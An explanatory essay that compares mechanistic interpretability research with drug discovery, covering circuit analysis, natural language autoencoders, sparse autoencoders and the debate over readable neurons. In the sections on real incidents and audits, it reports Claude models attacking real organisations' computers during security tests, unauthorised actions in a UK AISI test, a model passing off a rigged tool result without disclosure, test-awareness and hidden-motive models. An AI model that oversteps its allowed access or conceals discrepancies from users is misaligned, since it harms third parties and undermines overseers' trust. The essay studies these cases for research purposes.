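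*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the Heart Rhythm Society's summary of the later results, reports 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo. The reason for the difference remained unknown. If the extra beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have left the death rate unchanged. Since it rose, the drugs must have done harm by some other route, and the trial can't show whether the beats were dangerous. The trial is clear evidence against the fourth premise and leaves the second in doubt.

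A developer could make the same mistake by steering a model away from flattery and checking only that the activation along the flattery direction had fallen. The answers might still be flattering, or might have become worse in some other way. An internal measurement is a good guide only if someone has compared it with the outcome. Doctors have made this comparison for CML. In IRIS, among patients whose BCR-ABL level had fallen at least a thousandfold after a year, an estimated 97.8% had not died of the disease at ten years, compared with 89.4% of the others.

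A treatment may also have the desired effect for a reason its developers did not suspect. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) examined drugs in various stages of clinical testing. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* reports that there were ten, supposedly acting on six proteins. Lin's team used CRISPR gene editing to remove each drug's supposed target from cancer cells. A drug that kills cells by acting on a protein should do nothing to cells that lack it, but all of the drugs worked as well as before. The cells could also multiply without the proteins, although earlier experiments with less precise tools had suggested otherwise. The team then showed that one of the drugs, OTS964, acts on a different protein, CDK11.

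These ten drugs were not a random sample, so the result can't be used to estimate how many cancer drugs have been given the wrong explanation. But researchers can apply the same test to steering. Suppose steering along some direction reduces flattery, and researchers think it does so by suppressing a particular feature. They can ablate that feature first and then steer. If flattery falls by as much as it did before, the steering must be working through something else. Imatinib passed an equivalent test, because it did not kill cells that lacked BCR-ABL.

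An intervention that fails the test may still be useful, just as OTS964 killed cancer cells. But its developers would have little basis for predicting its side effects or when it will stop working, and those predictions are much of the reason for seeking a mechanistic explanation.

### Drugs found without a known target

Even if researchers can understand a mechanism, doing so might not be the best way to find a treatment. In target-based drug discovery, they choose a molecule and look for compounds that act on it. They can also use phenotypic screening, which means testing large numbers of compounds on cells or animals and keeping any that have the desired effect. Phenotypic screening resembles unguided methods such as trying different prompts, because it requires no theory of why the successful compounds work.

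*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) examined 113 drugs that were the first to work in a new way and that US regulators approved from 1999 to 2013. Target-based research produced 78 of them, including 33 biologics, which are drugs such as antibodies. Researchers found another 33 without a hypothesis about the target, 25 of them by starting from compounds whose effects they already knew. Only eight came from phenotypic screening, which this analysis defined more narrowly than an earlier count had. The earlier count, which covered first-in-class small-molecule drugs approved from 1999 to 2008, had seemed to favour the unguided approach. It attributed 28 drugs to phenotypic screening and 17 to target-based research, in a period when the industry was concentrating on targets.

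Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, takes the opposite view. After reviewing about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years, Sadri concludes that target-based tests account for only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because Sadri's total includes drugs that chemists discovered long before they could identify molecular targets, while the 2014 count covers only first-in-class drugs from 15 recent years and includes biologics.

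These totals don't show which method is more efficient, because they count successes without counting attempts. If one approach produced 20 drugs from 1,000 projects and another produced 10 from 100, the second would have been five times as productive per project. The fifth premise needs a comparison that accounts for attempts, with guided and unguided methods given similar effort on the same problem. Medicine's record does show that guided research can produce important drugs and that people have found many others without it.

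### How networks differ from patients

Several obstacles in drug research are much smaller in research on neural networks. When vemurafenib failed in colorectal cancer, Kopetz and colleagues could not check directly whether it had suppressed the growth signal inside the tumours, because they had not taken tissue samples during treatment. A researcher who steers a model can record every activation before and after the intervention. Dooms concludes from this access that the field has no excuse for sloppy science.

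Copies of a network are also identical, so a researcher can run the same input through two copies, one with the intervention and one without. Ablating neuron A in the email scorer changed the score of one email from 7 to 2, and the difference must be due to the ablation. A patient in CAST received either a drug or a placebo, so the investigators needed hundreds of people in each group to be confident that the drugs, not chance, explained the extra deaths. IRIS lost its comparison group when most of the patients in it switched to imatinib. Researchers studying a network still have to choose which inputs to test, and an effect on a thousand prompts may not hold for the next thousand.

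Experiments on models are also far cheaper than drug development. According to Greka, a drug entering its first human studies has a 13% chance of approval, and each approved drug costs more than $1 billion in research on average and often takes over ten years. A failed edit to a model uses some computing time, and the researcher can restore the original weights. Researchers can therefore try many interventions and discard most of them, including those based on poor explanations.

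Biology has clearer units of study than neural networks do. Dooms points out that membranes separate the body's organs and that each organ has a clear internal structure, which gives researchers an obvious scale at which to study it. Engineers build networks in layers, but a layer doesn't correspond to any one function, and many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. Chemists who disagree about BCR-ABL can purify the protein and examine the same object, whereas two interpretability methods may divide the same activations into different features, with no accepted way to decide which division is right. The first premise is therefore a much more serious question for networks than it was for CML.

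BCR-ABL was also a convenient target because healthy cells don't make it. A model has no clear equivalent of a healthy cell, and an unwanted behaviour may share most of its components with a useful one. The components that make a chatbot flatter people could also help it be polite or detect that someone is upset, so removing them might stop the flattery but leave the chatbot tactless.

Developers can retrain a network with different data or a different objective, or even rebuild it from scratch, and medicine has no real equivalent. Imatinib had to improve on treatments under which most patients died within ten years, whereas an intervention based on interpretability has to compete with fine-tuning, which is often cheap and reasonably effective. The fifth premise is therefore harder to satisfy for networks. But retraining also gives developers an advantage over medical researchers, because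 they can use it to make a network easier to understand, as OpenAI did with its sparse models.

Retraining also limits how long a discovery stays useful. Nearly every person with CML has the same fused gene, so a decade of work on one protein could help patients for generations. A fix for one model works in all its copies, but developers now replace their leading models within months, and the new model may produce the same behaviour through different parts.

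## How a question about a network is made answerable

"Why does the model deceive?" is too vague for an experiment to answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that shows the difficulty. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

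This could be deception, since the user would assume that 491 came from the tool. The model might also have failed to process the tool's output, or relied on its own arithmetic, which happened to be correct. To find out which, researchers have to make seven choices. The table shows one set of choices for this case, alongside those from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how a model chooses between two names.

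| Choice | Misreported tool result | Choosing between two names |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Reporting a number that the tool did not return | Completing a sentence with the right name |
| Inputs | Arithmetic problems with a rigged tool | Sentences built from 15 templates |
| Contrasting case | The same problems with a working tool | The same sentences with three unrelated names |
| Number to measure | How much more probable 491 is than 492 | How much higher the right name scores than the wrong one |
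| Kind of part | Features | Attention heads |
| Level of description | Where the reported number comes from | A three-step procedure |
| What would count as failure | Changing the suspected source leaves the report unchanged | The proposed heads cannot do the task without the others |

The contrasting case determines which difference the experiment explains. Running the same problem with a working tool changes only the tool's result. If researchers instead compared the misreported sum with a request for a poem, they would find thousands of differences inside the model, nearly all of them irrelevant. The number should also reflect partial effects. Recording only whether the model reported 491 or 492 would miss an intervention that moved it most of the way from one answer to the other.

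*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes its levels of description from David Marr, who studied vision. Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. Researchers already have a network's complete implementation in its weights, so they usually want the algorithm.

People who use AI systems rarely ask questions this precisely. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would turn a doctor's or lawyer's question about a model into testable hypotheses about its internals.

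### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

The researchers filled their templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence they also made a counterpart with the same grammar but three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so the procedure has nothing to discard.

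To measure performance they used logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

probability of "Mary" ÷ probability of "John" = e^(logit difference)

The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

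The researchers then worked backwards from the output. They took one head at a time, replaced its activation with the one from the counterpart sentence, and measured how much the logit difference changed through that head's direct effect on the output. Having found the heads that mattered most, they looked for the earlier heads that influenced those. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

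- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Induction heads use that information to detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before.
- Duplicate token heads detect the same thing by attending directly from the second "John" to the first.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass the result on, which makes the name mover heads attend less to "John".
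- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from being confidently wrong.
- Backup name mover heads take over the copying when someone removes the regular name movers.

Each label is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. For the three name movers, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They had less evidence for the induction and duplicate token heads, and say they skipped some checks for lack of time.

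Finally, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the counterpart sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

### What the template left out

The 26 heads could not do the task alone. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer. The averages also preserved the grammar of each template. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small picks one name over another, but not how it recognises that a name should come next.

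The logit difference has a similar limitation, because it ignores every word except the two names. The right name had an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reused the task, gives the model's accuracy as 79.7%, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. Much of the gap may come from the scoring, since Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as correct whenever the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if some other word was more likely than both. The newer paper used the same templates to study the model's errors, by comparing sentences it got right with ones it got wrong.

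Every sentence in the original study repeated the subject's name and mentioned the other name once. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary having a good day. The model then rated "John", the wrong answer, as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

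This is good evidence that the circuit depends on repetition, although the researchers concede that someone could have found the weakness without knowing the circuit. They also could not fully explain the new errors. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which was absent from the original templates. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, a preliminary analysis again found a few heads with a strong direct effect on the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names.

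### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Researchers search for the circuit much as biologists investigate an organism. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook describe three activities the two fields share. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part, and recomposition puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues decomposed the task into three steps and localised them in groups of heads. They also ran the circuit without the other heads, which was a partial recomposition.

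Kästner and Crook find all three in research by Olah's team on the image recogniser InceptionV1. Some of its neurons seemed to detect curves, but they might have been responding to particular curved objects. The team tested them on artificial images and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or fill. It then traced the connections back through five layers, a circuit of about 50,000 parameters, and one researcher built a replacement by setting the weights by hand. The replacement responded to images much as the original did, which would be unlikely if the team had badly misunderstood the circuit.

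Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- It concerns the model itself, meaning the network, and not the larger system of prompts, tools and other software around it.
- It refers to things that exist in the network. An idealisation that merely helps people make predictions does not qualify.
- It gives the causal steps from input to output, without gaps.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

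Wang and colleagues' account clearly meets the first and last conditions. It does not fully meet the third, because it leaves the role of the MLPs unexplained and the researchers do not know what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

These conditions rule out several kinds of explanation that might seem adequate for the misreported sum, including correlations. Suppose a probe for dishonesty reacts whenever the model gives a number that its tool did not return. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not yet say that the activations represent dishonesty, because the probe shows only that the information is present. Following earlier philosophical work, they also require that the model perform worse without the information and that inserting it into another run make the model err in a predictable way.

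A summary of behaviour, such as "the model ignores tools that return surprising results", may be accurate and useful for prediction without identifying what inside the model causes the behaviour. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture would not explain why it outweighed the apple. Researchers found the explanation in neurons that respond to both pictures and written words.

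The model's own explanation of its answer is also insufficient. If the user asks where 491 came from, the model generates a new answer, and the process that produces it may differ from the one that produced 491. Reasoning that the model wrote before answering is better evidence, but it can omit things that influenced the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify reading such text as studying the system, not the model.

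### Questions about real incidents

Investigators now ask similar questions about harm that AI models have actually done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

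Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These explanations summarise behaviour. Investigators also want to know what a model represented when it acted and, as Lindsey notes, which parts of the context drove its decisions. The first question can be made more precise by asking whether the model represented the target as a stranger's computer when it attacked, and the second by asking whether it would have attacked if its instructions had not mentioned a simulation.

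Such questions are harder to test than the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues could generate 100,000 sentences for that task, while Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as the four it already knew about. The UK test at least provides a contrast, since 34 runs involved no unauthorised actions, but two runs of an agent can differ in hundreds of ways by the time one goes wrong.

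The model's own words are the easiest evidence to collect. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The model mentioned in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the target might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model later, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and the other 21% as a real machine that was part of the exercise. The reasoning and the later answers agree, but a model that recognised its mistake and avoided writing about it could have produced the same text. Investigators need evidence from the activations to rule that out.

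### Natural language autoencoders

Investigators who open a long transcript often don't know which feature to look for. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into a written description, so that people can read through a model's activations and form hypotheses. An NLA works with copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run text through the original model, which they keep fixed, and record its activation at one token.
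2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

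fraction explained = 1 − (error of the NLA ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first train the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a text. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first stage, some early versions produced garbled text even as their scores improved. But that stage may also have taught the verbaliser to write what Opus 4.5 would expect a model to think, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

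For the misreported sum, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature influences an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for the 92 in the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, though this conclusion has weaker support than the one about the calculation.

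NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The user had mentioned vodka, but when the researchers changed it to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

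Another way to test a description is to edit it. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the NLA indicated that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

### Audit results and the need for confirmation

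Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this in its response. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These figures are better for comparing situations than for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if even one description showed suspicion. Sampling a different number of tokens would have given a different rate.

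They also gave AI auditors the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors with NLAs identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, while those with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the auditors could search only the first part of the training data, which contained documents about the motive, searching worked well and NLAs did not help.

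The descriptions often contain false statements. In the rhyme example, one quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but claims about what a model represents internally can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for general themes and for claims that recur at several tokens, and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

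Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a library's shelf mark leads a reader to the right book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a similar system's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

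One response is to judge each claim in a description separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

There is some evidence from models other than Claude that NLAs can reveal what a model represents. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They had an NLA describe how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at naming an essay writer's native language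 from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay.

NLAs have been less successful at showing what drove a decision. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. A separate model then had to predict, from an NLA description alone, whether the mark had made a difference. Its performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better NLA designs did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. To find out whether the mention of a simulation led a model to attack, an investigator would probably learn more by deleting that sentence and running the test again.

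## Whether networks have parts that people can name

Wang and colleagues could summarise the indirect object circuit in a few lines because each group of heads seemed to have one job. The first premise of the argument from medicine is that unwanted behaviours also have parts that people can describe. But attention heads are large parts, and the study did not explain the MLPs, which contain the model's neurons. Many researchers thought single neurons were too tangled to study, and they spent several years building replacements. In 2026 some of them began to argue that the neurons had always been readable.

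There are four main candidates for the basic unit:

- A neuron, whose activation the network itself computes, so nobody has to train or choose anything to obtain it.
- A direction, which anyone can define, so researchers need separate evidence that the network uses it.
- A dictionary item, which is one of the many directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, together with a rule for how active it is on each input.
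- A curve or surface in the space of activations, which takes two or more directions to describe.

Whether developers intervene on single neurons or on directions in a network's activations affects what they can change. If a single neuron contributes to both flattery and politeness, a direction that separates the two might let a developer remove only the flattery.

### Superposition

*Zoom In* described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They noted that some neurons correspond to clear features, but that this seemed rare in large language models.

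A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features but has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored vector entry by entry with that feature's direction and adds the results. If only feature 1 is active, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are:

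(1, −0.5, −0.5)

The two negative readings are interference from feature 1. A ReLU turns them into zeros, which leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both active, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are:

(0.5, 0.5, −1)

After the ReLU, the network still recovers the right two features, but each at half its proper strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel out, and the stored vector is the same as when none are active.

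This arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, an active feature overlaps with another about 2% of the time. If each is active on half of all inputs, an active feature overlaps with another 75% of the time. Many properties of text are rare, so a language model could in principle store far more features than it has dimensions, with little interference.

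Neither of the two stored numbers corresponds to a single feature. The first, for example, is −0.5 both when feature 2 is active and when feature 3 is. If large networks work like this, they contain parts that people could name, but researchers can't find them by looking at one neuron at a time.

Polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence for superposition, because they can arise without it. A layer with two neurons could represent two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere, and a rotation would separate them perfectly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers and grantmakers treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, and that this has led to some confused research proposals.

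### How a sparse autoencoder works

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can try to separate overlapping features without knowing in advance what they are. Its encoder takes an activation vector x from the model under study and computes how active each dictionary item is. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the items' directions in those amounts:

- encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
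- decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here f is the list of item activations, the columns of W_dec are the items' directions, and the Ws and bs are numbers that training sets. There are more items than x has entries, often many times more. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the items, and researchers choose λ to set how heavily it counts. (Later versions enforce sparsity in other ways.)

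The penalty matters because a large dictionary can write the same vector in many ways. In the three-feature example, (1, 0) is one unit of the first direction. But the three directions add up to zero, so (1, 0) is also two units of the first plus one each of the second and third. Both versions reconstruct the vector exactly, but the penalty is λ for the one-direction version and 4λ for the three-direction version. Training therefore favours the true version, which has a single active item.

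*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the true features to be recoverable. Under certain assumptions, a network that learns to classify its inputs also learns the features underlying the data, up to a linear transformation that may stretch and mix them but preserves them. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a long list of mostly zeros from a shorter list of measurements, can then separate the features if few are active at once. Predicting the next token is a form of classification, so the result may carry over to language models, depending on how well real text fits the assumptions.

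The early results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They rated the neurons' interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Many dictionary items seemed much clearer, including one that appeared to represent God. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image model, and found curve detectors that did not correspond to single neurons. The method also divided some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

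### Where the dictionaries fell short

On closer inspection, the dictionary items looked less reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that an item like the one for God might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams also got different results when they made dictionaries of the same model. Even a single team can get different items by retraining the autoencoder from another random starting point, so an item that looks like a discovery about the model may not appear in the next run.

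The size of the dictionary also affects what it contains. A single item for elephants in a small dictionary may split into separate items for elephants in zoos, in the wild and on coats of arms in a larger one. Researchers have no obvious way to decide which dictionary contains the model's real features.

The penalty leads to a related problem called absorption. Suppose a model represents an elephant by adding three perpendicular directions of length 1, for "large", "grey" and "has a trunk". Rebuilding this vector from three separate items would incur a penalty of 3λ. A single elephant item pointing along the sum would incur about 1.7λ, because the sum has length √3. Training may therefore produce an elephant item and leave the "large" item inactive whenever the text is about elephants, even though the model's activations still contain the "large" direction. Ablating the "large" item would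 then change how the model handles whales and lorries but not elephants.

Dictionaries also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and whatever they fail to reproduce is left in an error term that nobody can interpret. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2025 that this kind of loss can matter in practice. When the team tried to recognise harmful requests, including kinds that were absent from the training examples, a simple probe on the model's raw activations did better than probes that used dictionary items. However, the researchers could already label the property they were testing for. A dictionary has most to offer when someone doesn't yet know what to look for, and a probe is less help then because it needs labelled examples.

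The most awkward result for the dictionaries is that the usual overall scores for sparse autoencoders were often similar whether the transformers had been trained or still had random weights. One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. For example, a random network still turns "elephant" into a distinctive vector, so an elephant item can appear in the dictionary even though the network has learned nothing about elephants. Some items from the trained models did clearly reflect learned computation, but a high average score can't show that a dictionary has captured it.

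### Back to neurons

While some researchers were finding these faults, others tested whether neurons were as bad as the field had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with dictionary items in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

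For each version of the task, the researchers took 300 pairs of sentences and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's several hundred thousand neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, and circuits made of dictionary items were no smaller. When the researchers ablated those 200 neurons instead, the preference almost disappeared.

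Earlier comparisons had favoured the dictionaries partly because researchers measured neurons in the wrong place. An MLP computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. Researchers had been using the individual entries of that output. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They argue that features are more likely to line up with neurons because the network applies its nonlinear rule to each neuron separately, whereas it does nothing comparable to the entries of the output. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap between neurons and dictionaries.

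A circuit of only 200 neurons could do a job without any of those neurons having a meaning that a person could put into words. A second experiment provides some evidence on whether parts of a network have such meanings. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, the researchers found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as working out which state the city is in.

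### The cat and car neuron

The strongest claim for neurons comes from Nick Cammarata, who had helped to discredit them. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and later started the OpenAI project that, in 2023, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its most famous examples.

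On this account, the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that an October 30 revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. Testing the neuron on images of bare V shapes could help show how much of the response comes from the shape alone.

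A good name for the neuron would not make it a better place to intervene. If a developer ablated it to stop the network from recognising cats, the network might also become worse at recognising cars, whether people describe the neuron as a mixture of two objects or as a detector of one shape. But knowing about the shape would help the developer predict this side effect and less obvious ones, such as changes in how the network responds to foxes and pool tables.

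*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, which was another reason for pessimism. Cammarata retrained the network with design changes that other engineers had later introduced to help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should have to pack more unrelated features into each. But when Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, a single neuron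 in the smaller ones covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining odd combinations come from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some text in Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that both involved "pr" words too.

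### How many neurons have one job

The figure that attracted most attention was a count of neuron poles from Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so negative activations push the stream in the opposite direction from positive ones and can mean something different. The audit therefore treats the two ends, or poles, separately.

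An automated tool examined the contexts in which each pole was active and judged whether they belonged together. By the resulting estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the results depend on several choices:

- The percentages change with how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.
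- They also depend on what counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together.
- The tool made mistakes. It looked only at the text before each activation, so it classed some of the *Titanic* neuron's activity as unrelated when the neuron was anticipating the word "boat".

In some smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

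Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures for the share of readable neurons are not directly comparable. They come from different models and use different criteria. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but how generously the researcher defines "one main meaning" could make a much larger difference.

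IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda finds the work interesting. His main objection is that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and he thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the two sides can disagree about the same evidence. Someone who knows how it developed can see one meaning that grew, but two meanings would be a reasonable count for someone who sees only the finished neuron.

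### Tests that do not depend on counting meanings

One way around this dispute is to check whether a description of a neuron predicts what it does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, using a different Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A second model, given only this description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy.

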